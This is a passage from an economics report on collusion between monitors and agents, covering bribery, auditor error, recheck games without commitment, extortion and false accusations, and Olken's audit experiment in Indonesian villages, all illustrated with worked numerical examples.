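The principal can do the same with any side agreement by working out what each party would have after the bribe and offering them exactly that for telling the truth. Everyone's payoff stays the same, including the principal's, so no contract with bribes can beat the best contract without them. The principal may even do better, because it now learns what happened and can adjust its other terms. If bribes lose some of their value in the transfer, the principal can also avoid that loss by paying the monitor directly.

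Preventing collusion can still be expensive. In the example, even under the best contract available, the company loses 3 a year on average because the engineer is corruptible. By this argument, tolerating bribes wouldn't recover any of that loss.

It also relies on strong assumptions. The principal must foresee the side agreement accurately enough to copy it, be free to set any payments, and be able to change those payments without causing problems elsewhere. The last assumption fails in Polinsky and Shavell's example, where a reward large enough to stop bribery would lead to false accusations.

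The workshop could also pay the engineer not to inspect the machines at all, a deal made too early for the argument above to cover. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility and a cost of inspecting to Tirole's model. They find that the principal can ignore such deals if inspections are cheap and likely to turn something up. A likely reason is that Tirole's optimal contract pays the monitor less for finding nothing than for finding proof of either kind, so a monitor who doesn't inspect gives up the chance of higher pay.

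### How much the monitor dislikes risk

A bonus for damaging evidence makes the monitor's income uncertain, and the cost of preventing collusion depends largely on how much the monitor minds.

Keeping a monitor honest costs the company nothing if the monitor doesn't mind variable pay. The company can cut the engineer's base salary by 3.5 and offer a bonus of 14 for proving that the machines are good, which the engineer can do a quarter of the time. The engineer earns the same on average and has no reason to hide anything. The company's average profit returns to 156, what it would be if the engineer had always been honest.

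In the 1985 working paper, Tirole makes a related point about hierarchies in which the principal can measure its own income. A risk-neutral monitor could take on all the risk by guaranteeing the principal a fixed income and keeping whatever was left. The monitor would then be supervising the agent for its own benefit, so it would bear any loss from a secret deal with the agent. Tirole doubts that this describes many real supervisors, who, like other employees, dislike risk.

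At the other extreme, the engineer is so averse to risk that they judge a job only by the lowest pay they might receive. A bonus doesn't make the job more attractive to this engineer, so the company can't cut the base salary to fund it and would have to pay both in full. It does better to give the bonus money to the workshop, whose owner places at least some value on it. The company then treats good machines the same whether or not there is proof, and the engineer suppresses proof that the machines are good. The engineer still passes on proof that they are bad, because that helps the workshop, so the company is in effect paying for the workshop's advocate.

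Real monitors are somewhere in between. Suppose the engineer values a one-in-four chance of a bonus of 14 the same as a guaranteed 2.5, although the bonus costs the company 3.5 on average. The company can then cut the salary by only 2.5, so keeping the engineer honest costs it 1 on average.

With a risk-averse monitor, the best contract spreads the incentive across several states. The monitor earns most for proving that the task was easy, less for proving that it was hard, and least for finding nothing. Low pay for finding nothing makes hiding proof less tempting, so the top bonus can be smaller. The contract also deters bribes by letting the agent keep a little more when the monitor proves the task was easy than it would have kept with an honest monitor.

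A legal minimum on pay has much the same effect as extreme risk aversion, because the company can't recover the bonus by cutting the salary. Baliga points out that Tirole mainly used this second approach in a 1992 paper, with a risk-neutral monitor and agent whose losses were limited. There too, the principal is better off employing a monitor with hard information, even a corruptible one. The small difference between 153 and 152 in the example illustrates this.

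### Auditors who make mistakes

In Tirole's model, the monitor either has proof or has no evidence, and it is never wrong. Kofman and Lawarrée relaxed this assumption in their 1993 model of shareholders, a manager and an auditor whose information is imperfect.

To see the effect of auditing mistakes, suppose a manager can gain 14 by claiming that an easy task was hard. An auditor checks every manager who makes the claim, and gives a bad report on 90 percent of liars and 10 percent of honest managers. If a bad report carries a penalty of *P*, a liar expects to lose 0.9*P* and an honest manager 0.1*P*. The shareholders have to raise wages by 0.1*P* or honest managers won't take the job, and liars collect the raise too. A liar's net expected loss is therefore only 0.8*P*, so *P* has to be 17.5 to cancel the gain of 14.

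With an incorruptible auditor, this arrangement costs the shareholders nothing, because they recover the higher wages through penalties. A corruptible auditor needs a reward of 17.5 for filing a bad report, because the manager would pay up to that much to suppress it. Nobody lies under this contract, so every bad report is a mistake, and the shareholders pay the reward for each one. If they can't cut the auditor's base salary to compensate, this costs them an average of 1.75 for every manager who claims a hard task.

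The cost rises quickly as the auditor gets worse. If 60 percent of liars and 40 percent of honest managers get bad reports, the penalty has to be 70, and the rewards cost 28 per honest manager. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the shareholders would be better off firing the auditor and letting managers with easy tasks keep their 14. The penalty also has to be collectable. If a manager has only 5 to lose, even the better auditor can't deter a lie worth more than 4. Both effects fit Kofman and Lawarrée's finding that auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager's liability is high.

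Unlimited penalties don't solve the problem of collusion. With an honest auditor and a risk-neutral manager, even an inaccurate audit would be enough, because the shareholders could attach a huge penalty to a bad report and compensate managers for the risk. If the auditor is corruptible, a larger penalty makes the manager willing to pay a larger bribe, so the shareholders must also raise the auditor's reward for honest reporting. In the 1993 model, production therefore stays below the efficient level even when punishments are unbounded, everyone is risk-neutral and auditing is free. The shareholders also do better by deterring lying less than they could.

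Besides the internal auditor, who costs nothing to use but may collude, the model has an external auditor who never colludes but charges a fee. Kofman and Lawarrée show that the shareholders' best contract may use both, sending in the external auditor at random.

In the running example, a few random external audits can be enough to prevent collusion. Suppose an external audit always uncovers a hidden bad report, which then costs the internal auditor 200, mostly in future earnings, and the manager 100. Hiding a bad report saves the manager 17.5. If the external auditor checks 5.8 percent of the managers whom the internal auditor clears, the combined expected loss from hiding a bad report is also 17.5, so the shareholders no longer need to offer a reward. At 20 per external audit, the random audits cost about 1.05 per honest manager, compared with 1.75 for paying the internal auditor to be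 honest and 20 for using the external auditor every time. If each external audit cost more than 33, the rewards would be cheaper than the random audits.

Tirole's company and the shareholders in the auditing example both pay for honesty because damaging evidence sometimes appears even under the best contract they can write. In Tirole's model, the task is easy half the time whatever anyone does, and in the auditing example, honest managers sometimes get bad reports by mistake.

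### Evidence about effort

In Kessler's model, the monitor looks instead for hard evidence of how much effort the agent chose to make, which it may or may not find. The possibility of collusion then costs the principal nothing.

The reason is the same one that made the reward of 100 free in the running example. The principal can promise the monitor a reward as large as any bribe the agent could offer. The agent then expects the principal to see any evidence of shirking, so the agent doesn't shirk, and the principal never pays the reward because there is nothing to report. The damaging evidence here exists only if the agent creates it, whereas in Tirole's workshop the machines were sometimes good by luck, which kept producing evidence that the company had to pay for.

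The result also holds for any kind of penalty the principal can impose on the agent. In the 1993 auditing model, by contrast, whether the auditor was worth having depended partly on the size of the manager's liability.

Kessler's companion paper, *Optimal Monitoring in Hierarchical Relationships* (2000), finds that collusion adds a cost only if the evidence can be falsified. With hard evidence, which can't be falsified, the principal can achieve the efficient outcome if monitoring is precise enough, even when punishments are limited. Kessler concludes that a principal should monitor what an agent does rather than test for ability or technology hidden from the principal.

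For the company, this would mean having the engineer check the workshop's effort instead of testing its machines. The advice is sensible if effort leaves clear evidence, as it might on an assembly line. It is less helpful for a research team, where someone who worked hard and got nowhere can look the same as someone who didn't work. If the monitor sometimes finds evidence of shirking against people who worked, the principal again has to pay for mistakes.

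### When tolerating bribes is cheaper

Many monitors would refuse a bribe even if they would profit from taking it, unlike the monitors discussed so far. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, study a principal who can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. To deter collusion, the principal has to reward both for refusing bribes, although the honest ones would have refused anyway. Allowing collusion avoids paying those rewards, but managers are then less afraid of being caught because some auditors will take bribes.

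In the earlier example, the auditor gives bad reports to 90 percent of liars and 10 percent of honest managers. Suppose a manager can pay at most 17.5, half of all tasks are easy, and dishonest auditors accept almost any bribe. Rewarding every auditor costs 1.75 per hard task, or about 0.88 per manager. If the shareholders pay no rewards and 80 percent of auditors are honest, the penalty deters only 80 percent as much. It cancels 11.2 of the 14 that a manager gains by lying, so the shareholders have to let managers with easy tasks keep the other 2.8. This costs 1.4 per manager, so the shareholders should pay the rewards. If 90 percent of auditors are honest, allowing bribes costs only 0.7 per manager, so the shareholders should allow them. The two policies cost the same when 87.5 percent of auditors are honest.

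The equivalence principle fails here because it would cost the principal more to replace the manager's secret bribe with an official payment than it costs the manager to pay the bribe. The principal doesn't know which auditors are dishonest, so it would have to pay the honest ones the same amount.

*Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008) finds that the principal may also do best to allow bribery when the monitor can make false accusations, because rewards for refusing bribes give the monitor a reason to extort money from agents.

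A monitor's mistakes can also make collusion useful when the monitor watches more than one agent. In *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy*, Che, Huang and Zhang (2021) consider a manager at a pharmaceutical company who hires two researchers to develop a drug. The manager can see whether the drug works but not who contributed, so each researcher is tempted to let the other do the work. A supervisor monitors both researchers. With some probability the supervisor is efficient and sees who worked. Otherwise the supervisor gets one of four signals at random: both worked, neither worked, only the first worked, or only the second worked.

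If the supervisor is efficient 60 percent of the time, the signal is wrong 30 percent of the time. In 10 percent of cases, two researchers who both worked look as if they both shirked. The manager can recognise this mistake because the contract gives each researcher a reason to work as long as the other does. Both should therefore be working, so a signal that both shirked must be wrong.

A collusion-proof contract works badly in this case. It pays a researcher only after a good signal. After a bad signal, it pays the same amount to the supervisor, who then has no reason to sell the researcher a better report. When the signal wrongly shows that both researchers shirked, the supervisor gets the money and the researchers get nothing for their work. Paying the researchers as if the signal had been good costs no more and gives them a stronger reason to work.

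The manager can't easily write this correction into a collusion-proof contract, because the supervisor can make a deal with one researcher at the other's expense. Suppose the contract pays both researchers when the signal shows that both shirked. The supervisor and the first researcher could agree to report that only the second shirked. The first would still get paid, the supervisor would collect the reward for exposing the second, and the second would get nothing. The substitution argument behind the equivalence principle works when everyone affected by a side agreement is part of it. Che and colleagues attribute the principle's failure to this harm to the excluded agent.

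In this model, the manager should ignore a very inaccurate supervisor and pay only for results. With a supervisor of intermediate accuracy, the manager should allow some collusion, because it helps correct wrong signals. A very accurate supervisor makes few mistakes to correct, so a collusion-proof contract is best. The manager also has no reason to allow collusion when there is only one agent. A signal that a single agent shirked might well be true, and letting the agent pay the supervisor for a better report would weaken the incentive to work.

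Che and colleagues are cautious about applying this. They would rather make supervisors accurate and then prevent collusion, and they expect the benefits of tolerating collusion to shrink in long relationships, as supervisors gain experience and principals learn which ones are reliable. They also cite work showing that tolerance can be best even with hard information, such as Yeon-Koo Che's 1995 paper on regulators who hope to work for the industry later. The prospect of a payoff can lead a regulator to monitor more carefully, much as bribes gave Mookherjee and Png's inspector a reason to look for pollution.

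Preventing collusion can still be the best policy when there are more opportunities for it. Vafaï (2015), in *La collusion dans les firmes*, adds deals between the principal and the monitor to the standard model, where only the monitor and the agent can collude. A company might persuade its engineer to hide proof of the agent's good work to avoid paying for it. Vafaï finds that the company does better to stop both kinds of deal than to allow one or both.

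## When the chance of being caught is chosen during the game

In the last section, a few random external audits kept an auditor honest, but only because everyone trusted the shareholders to keep paying for them. The running example likewise assumes that the agency rechecks as often as it promised at the start, whatever the inspector reports. But an agency that has found nothing for years might reasonably question whether to keep spending money on rechecks.

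Suppose the agency makes no promise about rechecking and decides whether to recheck after it has read the report. A recheck costs *c* and always exposes any hidden violation. If there is one, the agency recovers *F*, which includes any fine it collects and any damage it can still undo. If *c* is 5 and *F* is 100, rechecking a clean report is worthwhile when the chance that the report is false is more than 5 percent.

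### Honest reports make rechecks pointless

If every clean report were true, a recheck would cost 5 and find nothing, so the agency would stop rechecking. With *q* at zero, the condition for honest reporting becomes *R* ≥ *k*, which fails because the inspector's reward is 20 and the factory's penalty is 100. A factory that violated would then bribe the inspector, making clean reports unreliable. Rechecks therefore can't keep every report honest, because they are worth doing only if some reports are false.

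A reward doesn't have this problem. The agency can sign a contract to pay 100 for proof of a violation, and an inspector who brings the proof can insist on payment. It is harder to hold the agency to a promise to recheck factories reported as clean, since neither the factory nor the inspector would complain if the agency skipped the recheck.

Full deterrence fails for the same reason. If no factory dumped waste, the agency wouldn't recheck, so a factory could dump, pay a bribe of 20 and still gain 20. But if every factory dumped and bribed, each recheck would earn the agency 95, so it would recheck every clean report. Inspectors would then refuse bribes, and the factories would lose 60 by dumping.

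### The mixed equilibrium

The outcome lies between these extremes, with some factories dumping and the agency rechecking some of the reports. This is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side randomises between its options with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its own. The players don't have to randomise literally, because the effect is the same if 5 percent of factories dump and the agency can't tell which ones.

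When the factory makes the bribe offer, a hidden violation costs it *R* + *q*(*L* + *D*) and gains it *b*. It is indifferent between dumping and complying when the two are equal, which happens at

*q* = (*b* − *R*)/(*L* + *D*).

In the running example this is 20/300, or 0.067. At that rate a factory and an inspector together still save 60 by hiding a violation, so they hide every violation. Every report is clean, and the chance that a report is false is the share of factories that dump. The agency is indifferent about rechecking when this share times *F* equals *c*, so the violation rate is *c*/*F*, or 5 percent.

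If more than 5 percent of factories dumped, every recheck would be profitable, and the agency would recheck until dumping was no longer worthwhile. If fewer did, the agency would stop rechecking, and dumping would become worthwhile again.

The factory's payoffs therefore determine how often the agency rechecks, and the agency's payoffs determine how often factories dump:

| Change to the running example | Reports rechecked | Factories that violate |
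|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 5% |
| *L* rises from 200 to 400 | 4% | 5% |
| *k* rises from 100 to 200 | 6.7% | 5% |
| *b* rises from 40 to 70 | 16.7% | 5% |
| *R* rises from 20 to 30 | 3.3% | 5% |
| *R* rises from 20 to 50 | 0 | 0 |
| *c* rises from 5 to 10 | 6.7% | 10% |
| *F* rises from 100 to 250 | 6.7% | 2% |

Doubling the inspector's penalty makes collusion riskier, but the agency responds by rechecking less, which cancels the effect. The agency doesn't gain from doing fewer rechecks. For every 100 factories, it originally spends 33 on rechecks and recovers 33. With the higher penalty it spends 20 and recovers 20, and five factories still dump their waste. A reward above 40 prevents collusion even if the agency never rechecks, because the factory would have to pay more for silence than it gains by dumping.

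Spengler (2014), in *Detection and Deterrence in the Economics of Corruption*, traces this kind of result to George Tsebelis, who used it in 1989 to challenge Gary Becker's case for high fines and a low chance of detection. In Tsebelis's game, a higher fine reduces inspections but doesn't change the amount of crime.

### What a promise is worth

If the agency could commit to a recheck rate, it would recheck slightly more than 6.7 percent of reports and no factory would dump. With no violations to find, the rechecks would be a net cost of 33 per 100 factories. Without commitment, the agency rechecks about as often, but five in every 100 factories dump. The rechecks then only pay for themselves, so if each violation does 100 of damage, the net loss is 500 per 100 factories. Being able to commit is therefore worth about 467 per 100 factories.

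In other models, the number of audits changes as well. In *Auditing Without Commitment*, Khalil studies a principal who sets production targets for an agent with hidden costs and can audit the agent's claims. The principal audits more often when it can't commit than when it can. It also asks an agent who claims high costs to produce more than the principal would ask if it knew those costs were real, probably because some of these agents are lying and could produce the extra output cheaply. A higher target also makes the lie more profitable, which would explain the additional audits.

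Even so, most theory assumes that the principal can commit. *Mediated audits*, which studies whether a go-between can help a principal who can't, notes that the two major contract theory textbooks deal almost exclusively with principals who can commit.

### What the result depends on

Raising *L* leaves violations at 5 percent only if *F* stays the same. That assumption is reasonable if the inspector's loss is a ruined career, which brings the agency no money. But if the agency collects both penalties, *F* is 300 and the violation rate is 1.7 percent. Raising *L* to 400 then raises *F* to 500 and cuts violations to 1 percent. Spengler makes the same point about Tsebelis's game, where higher fines reduce crime if the inspector's reward rises with them.

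The factory must also have most of the bargaining power. As before, if the inspector gets more than a quarter of the joint gain, the factory complies even without rechecks.

Rechecks may also miss hidden violations. If a recheck exposes only half of them, a report must be twice as likely to be false for a recheck to be worthwhile to the agency. Violations then rise to 10 percent and rechecks to 13.3 percent.

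Inspectors hide every violation only because the factories are all alike. Suppose 30 out of 100 factories would save 120 rather than 40 by dumping, so they would dump even if the inspector reported them. If their inspectors hid everything, 30 percent of clean reports would be false and the agency would recheck them all. In equilibrium, the agency rechecks 26.7 percent of clean reports, the rate at which a bribe no longer benefits the factory and the inspector. The other 70 factories comply, and inspectors report about 26 of the 30 violations. They hide just under four, which makes 5 percent of the clean reports false. So rechecks can lead inspectors to report most violations if the penalty fails to deter some of the factories.

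Finally, the game ends after one round. An agency that deals with the same factories every year might do an unprofitable recheck now to keep a reputation for strictness. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) models this with two players and no monitor to bribe. In each period, a sender privately chooses whether to deceive a receiver, who publicly chooses whether to check. Some senders are always honest and some receivers always check, but neither player knows whether the other is one of these.

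The receiver checks when its trust in the sender is low, and the sender deceives only when it doubts that the receiver is vigilant. Checks become rarer as the sender builds a reputation for honesty. More patient players need fewer checks, since a sender caught lying loses the relationship. The receiver's reputation for vigilance is much more fragile. A truly vigilant receiver always checks, so skipping even one check reveals that the receiver isn't truly vigilant. An agency could use a reputation for vigilance in place of a binding promise, but maintaining it would be expensive if the agency had to recheck everybody.

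### When harsher penalties increase corruption

Spengler also studies games in which two people must cooperate to commit the offence. A client decides whether to offer an official a bribe, the official decides whether to accept it and do the client a favour, and an honest investigator decides whether to look into the case. In this report's terms, the client is the agent, the official is the monitor, and the investigator makes the principal's decision about rechecks. The investigator gains most from catching a completed deal and less from catching an offer the official refused, and wastes effort if there was no offer.

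In the equilibrium where all three randomise, a higher penalty for the client leads to more corruption. With Spengler's illustrative numbers, clients offer bribes in 48 percent of cases and officials accept 29 percent of the offers, so about 14 percent of cases end in a completed bribe. If the client's penalty for offering a bribe rises from 8 to 12, Spengler's formulas imply that clients offer bribes in 40 percent of cases and officials accept 43 percent of the offers, so completed bribes rise to about 17 percent of cases.

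The investigator can't respond by looking less often, as the agency did in the recheck game. The official's penalties haven't changed, so if investigations dropped at all, the official would accept every bribe. Clients will therefore keep making offers only if the official accepts more of them, and the investigator will remain indifferent between investigating and not investigating only if there are fewer offers. Refused offers then become rarer, so completed bribes have to increase to keep investigating worthwhile.

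A higher penalty for the official has the opposite effect. Raising it from 4 to 5 reduces completed bribes to about 11 percent. Spengler therefore recommends harsh penalties for officials and light ones for clients.

Rewarding officials for reporting bribes can also increase bribery. When an official quietly refuses a bribe, the client is punished only if the investigator looks into the case, whereas a client who is reported is certain to be punished. Clients will therefore keep offering bribes only if officials accept more often. With the original numbers, a reward just large enough to make reporting better than refusing raises completed bribes from 14 to 22 percent. A reward larger than the bribe would eliminate corruption.

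These results are less robust than the formulas make them look. Raising the client's penalty leaves corruption unchanged if the investigator's reward rises by as much. The bribe also has a fixed size, so a client can't offer a reluctant official more. In a version with several types of official, replacing 5 percent who refuse bribes with 5 percent who report them raises corruption by about 3 percent. When the size of the bribe can vary, a similar change raises corruption by less than 1 percent.

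Spengler also ran a small pilot experiment, in which a higher client penalty led to fewer offers and more acceptances, as predicted. But the sizes of these changes were far from those predicted, and completed bribes fell instead of rising. People find it hard to randomise at exactly the right odds, even in simpler games, so policymakers shouldn't rely on the prediction without better evidence.

### Auditors who are not worth sending

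In the recheck game, the agency can trust its own rechecks, but a company's owners may have to send an auditor who can also take bribes. Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, find that if the auditor's independence is fairly easy to compromise, such an auditor can be useless to a principal who can't commit to auditing, even when sanctions for fraud are very stiff.

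The recheck game suggests that this is because the owners will pay for an audit only if they expect it to recover more than it costs. If the manager can cheaply buy a clean report, the audit recovers nothing, so the owners don't order it. Sanctions for fraud help only if somebody is likely to discover the fraud later.

Khalil and Lawarree treat this risk of later discovery as the cost of collusion and conclude that owners need independent external auditors. Their model also gives a reason for the audit reforms of the time to focus on penalties for chief executives, which are part of *D* in the notation used here.

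### When looking takes effort

So far, the inspector has seen every violation without effort. If looking takes effort, the inspector also has to choose whether to look, and Mookherjee and Png found that a higher penalty for corruption may then increase pollution.

For example, suppose a thorough visit takes effort that the inspector values at 9, and nobody punishes inspectors for failing to look. The agency has committed to rechecking 10 percent of reports, and the factory and the inspector split their joint gain equally. Finding a violation is then worth 45 to the inspector, which is the 20 it could earn with an honest report plus half the joint gain of 50. Looking is worth the effort only if at least 20 percent of factories are dumping, so the equilibrium rate of dumping is 20 percent.

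If the agency raises the inspector's penalty from 200 to 300, the joint gain drops to 40 and finding a violation is worth only 40 to an inspector. Inspectors have less reason to look, so dumping rises to 22.5 percent. At a penalty of 700, bribery yields no gain, but a violation is worth only the reward of 20, and 45 percent of factories dump.

The agency can reverse this increase in dumping by paying inspectors more for reports. Without bribery, a reward of 45 brings dumping back down to 20 percent, and a reward of 90 cuts it to 10 percent. The fine of 100 covers either reward, whereas under bribery the agency collects no fine for the violations its inspectors find. This helps explain why Mookherjee and Png object to bribes as a way to motivate inspectors.

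A larger penalty for hiding evidence also doesn't deter an inspector from taking a bribe to collect none. Suppose the penalty is 700 and the reward is 20, which together are just enough to stop bribes after the inspector has found a violation. A factory that plans to dump could instead pay the inspector to stay away. The inspector would give up 11, the reward minus the effort. The factory would save 90, because it would face an expected loss of 10 from rechecks instead of the fine of 100. The penalty of 700 wouldn't apply, because the inspector wouldn't have hidden any evidence.

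The agency would have to raise the reward to 99 to make this deal unprofitable. Bac and Kucuksenel reach the same conclusion in their version of Tirole's model, where the principal prevents such deals by widening the gap between the monitor's pay for evidence and for an empty report. They also find cases in which the principal can ignore bribes for hiding evidence. In the example, a reward of 99 would prevent those bribes too, even if the penalty went back to 200.

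Bizzotto and De Chiara (2022), in *Frequent Audits and Honest Audits*, study a regulator who uses audits both to detect violations and to encourage a firm to invest in compliance. They find that more frequent audits require larger incentives to keep the auditor honest. One plausible reason is that an auditor who reports a fault can't take a bribe to stay silent about it at the next visit, and that future bribe is worth more when visits are frequent.

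A regulator with a larger budget therefore won't necessarily audit more often. It might do better to carry out fewer audits and spend the extra money on keeping them honest. Bizzotto and De Chiara also find that tolerating collusion can lead the firm to invest more in compliance, perhaps because a firm with nothing to hide doesn't have to pay bribes. A regulator with more freedom to design the auditor's pay may also be less willing to deter corruption.

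### Announced audits in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested what happens when a government announces audits and people have good reason to believe it. The experiment covered 608 villages in Java that were about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme. A typical village received about $8,800, and each project normally had a 4 percent chance of a government audit. Olken raised this chance to 100 percent in 283 randomly selected villages.

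These villages heard about the audit after they had received their funding but before they started building. The audit agency then confirmed it by letter, and its auditors visited one village in each selected subdistrict during construction to show that the agency was serious. The auditors read out their findings at public village meetings, so a dishonest official risked embarrassment and faced a small chance of prosecution.

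To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each road and worked out how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. He also built four short test roads to find out how much material is lost without any theft.

In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7 percent of the spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages that expected an audit. The difference is just short of statistical significance at the 5 percent level, but it is significant when smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls are included. One way of adjusting for the experiment's design reduces the effect on roads alone to 4.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

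The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the auditors' advice. Villages that had a visit during construction did no better than villages still waiting for one. But project officials gave more jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors didn't check.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The variable *q* measures the chance of being caught, which can be low even when an audit is certain. The auditors found some problem in 90 percent of the villages, usually a procedural one such as a missing receipt, but they rarely had enough evidence to prosecute anyone. Missing spending fell to about 6 percent in audited villages whose head faced an election within two years, which suggests that audits work better when someone can lose their job over the findings.

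If the auditors took bribes, the audits might only have spread the stolen money among more people. But their findings broadly agreed with the engineers' measurements, and villages with better marks for administration had less money missing. Olken concludes that the auditors weren't completely corrupt. He warns that bribery could become easier as villages get to know them, and suggests rotating auditors.

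Audits may also do less elsewhere. *Government Audits* (Cuneo, Leder-Luis and Vannutelli, 2023) reviews the studies that could establish cause and effect and finds benefits mostly in places where the state is neither very weak nor very strong, such as Brazil. The paper's explanation is that audits help only where there are abuses to find and a government able to detect and punish them.

In Java, each audit cost the government about $335 and reduced theft by about $468, so announcing the audits in advance was worthwhile. Most of the benefit came before the final auditors arrived. Once a road was finished, an audit cost the same but rarely produced strong evidence of theft, so a government deciding village by village at that point would probably have had little financial reason to send auditors.

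## False accusations, extortion and retaliation

A reward of 100 stops every bribe in the running example, but only because the inspector's information is hard. If the inspector's word is enough to convict, the same reward also pays the inspector for accusing innocent factories.

### Two limits on the reward

Suppose the monitor can accuse an agent without proof. Innocent agents protest, and the principal sometimes discovers that an accusation was false. Let *f* be the chance of this, and let *P* be what the monitor then loses, including the reward it has to hand back. A false accusation brings in *R* and costs an expected *fP*, so inventing violations doesn't pay as long as *R* ≤ *fP*. The reward must also still beat the bribe, which requires *R* ≥ *k* − *q*(*L* + *D*). Honest reporting therefore needs a reward in the range

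*k* − *q*(*L* + *D*) ≤ *R* ≤ *fP*.

Such a reward exists only if

*fP* + *q*(*L* + *D*) ≥ *k*.

*R* doesn't appear in this last condition. Raising the reward makes hiding a violation less tempting and inventing one more tempting, so it can't make up for weak checks on both. With *P* at 200, the running example gives these ranges:

| *q* | *f* | Smallest reward that beats the bribe | Largest reward that doesn't pay for invention | Is honest reporting possible? |
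|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 25 | 40 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 25 | 20 | No |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.2 | 100 | 40 | No |

In the second row, the agency could restore honest reporting by raising *P* to 250, rechecking 27 percent of clean reports instead of 25 percent, or cutting the fine to 95.

Raising *P* discourages honest reports if the principal sometimes disbelieves a true accusation. In the first row, any reward from 25 to 40 works. But if the agency wrongly rejects 10 percent of true accusations, refunding the fine and penalising the inspector, an honest report costs the inspector an expected 20 in penalties. The factory also has slightly less to fear from a report. With both changes, the smallest reward that beats the bribe rises to 35. If the agency wrongly rejects more than 15 percent, no reward works.

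### What extortion does to deterrence

Suppose the agency pays a reward of 25 even though *f* is only 0.1. Accusing an innocent factory then earns the inspector 25 − 20 = 5, so it accuses every factory it visits. A factory that complies pays the fine of 100 unless the agency discovers that the accusation is false, so it loses 90 on average. A factory that dumps its waste also pays 100 but saves 40, so it loses only 60. The reward intended to make the inspector honest therefore gives the factory a reason to dump.

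The inspector can do better than accuse everyone by turning to extortion, which means demanding money from an innocent agent under threat of a false report. An innocent factory would pay up to 90 to avoid an accusation, and the inspector would accept anything above 5. If they split the difference, the factory pays 47.5. Complying is then better than dumping by only 12.5, compared with 60 under an honest inspector.

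With a reward of 20, the inspector's threat is not credible, because it would gain nothing from a false accusation. The inspector would now hide a real violation, because doing so would save it and the factory a combined 5. But a hidden violation costs the factory at least 95, so the factory complies and no money changes hands. The agency is better off with an inspector who would take a bribe than with one who can extort.

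Polinsky and Shavell derive the same two limits on rewards for police officers. They find that when no reward satisfies both, the best one is either the highest that does not encourage false accusations or the lowest that eliminates bribes. Exceeding the first limit even slightly makes threats against innocent people credible. Raising the reward further increases both bribes and extortion payments, but offenders pay more often than innocent people do, so deterrence improves until bribery stops.

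One of their two numerical examples, described earlier, sets the reward at $638, the most the state can pay without encouraging false accusations. The other sets it at $9,600, which eliminates bribery but does encourage false accusations. An innocent person whom an officer threatens to frame then pays $9,386. The state accepts this in the example because only about 1 percent of innocent people face such a threat, so extortion costs innocent people about $103 on average.

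The paper also concludes that the state should punish framing as heavily as it can but should not punish extortion. In the factory example, suppose inspectors face an expected fine of 50 for extortion. The inspector now needs at least 55 to drop a false accusation, and the factory still prefers paying that to losing 90, so the fine only makes extortion more expensive for the victim. If the expected fine is 90, the inspector needs at least 95, which is more than the factory will pay. The inspector therefore goes ahead with the false accusation, and the factory loses 90.

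The argument assumes that the inspector would carry out the threat and that the factory knows this. Polinsky and Shavell accept that it can fail if some inspectors are bluffing, because a penalty for extortion would stop the bluffers without leading them to frame anyone. It can also fail if inspectors have to work to create opportunities for framing, because punishing extortion makes that work less profitable. Both situations seem common enough that the result is a weak reason to leave extortion unpunished in practice. It is a better reason to concentrate on exposing false accusations, because doing so removes the threat.

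### Why a principal may allow bribes but not extortion

Khalil and colleagues consider a principal with no honest outsider to check the monitor, so *q* and *f* are both zero. A monitor that could invent accusations freely would then be useless, because no reward could keep it honest. They therefore assume the intermediate kind of soft information mentioned earlier, in which the monitor can hide evidence alone but needs the agent's help to forge it. For example, a police officer can't turn a sober driver's blood sample into a drunk driver's, but the officer and a drunk driver can easily swap in a clean sample.

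In one model, an agent either works or shirks. High output proves that the agent worked. Low output may be due to bad luck, so the principal sends a monitor, who finds proof of work, proof of shirking, or nothing. Suppose that after low output the principal pays the agent 10 for proof of work and nothing otherwise. If the monitor finds nothing, the monitor and the agent can forge proof of work and share the 10.

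The principal can stop the forgery by paying the monitor 10 for admitting that it found nothing. But a monitor who has proof of work can then hide it and collect the 10. By threatening to do so, it can extort the whole wage from an agent who worked, without inventing any evidence against the agent. Paying the monitor 10 for proof of work as well doesn't solve the problem, because forged proof would then bring the pair 20.

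This leaves the principal with two options. It can prevent both kinds of corruption by paying the agent 10 for either proof of work or an empty report, and paying the monitor nothing. But then a shirker whom the monitor fails to catch also gets 10. Or it can pay only for proof of work and let the monitor and the agent forge it when there is none. If they split the money equally, the agent keeps 5 after a forgery and 10 after genuine proof.

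Suppose the monitor discovers the truth 80 percent of the time, and an agent who works has bad luck half the time. Under both options the principal also promises the monitor 10 for proof of shirking, which it never has to pay because the agent works. The agent can then expect to earn the following from the payments for low output:

| Policy | If the agent works | If the agent shirks | Gain from working | Cost to the principal |
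|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent bribery and extortion | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Allow bribery | 4.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Allow extortion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best contract in the model may allow bribery but never allows extortion. Bribery gives the agent a stronger reason to work at the same cost. Under extortion, the monitor takes the wage whether or not it has seen the agent work, so the agent has no reason to work.

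Nobody shirks under the contract, so every bribe comes from an agent who worked and was unlucky twice. It is therefore slightly misleading to describe the bribe as a penalty for bad behaviour, as Khalil and colleagues do. The bribe still encourages work because a shirker would have to pay it more often (twice as often in the example).

The result depends on how the agent and the monitor split the 10 when they bargain after a forgery. If the agent keeps nearly all of it, the bribe is too small to act as a penalty, and the principal may as well prevent both kinds of corruption. If the monitor takes all of it, the gain from working rises to 4, the same as if the principal could prevent extortion at no cost.

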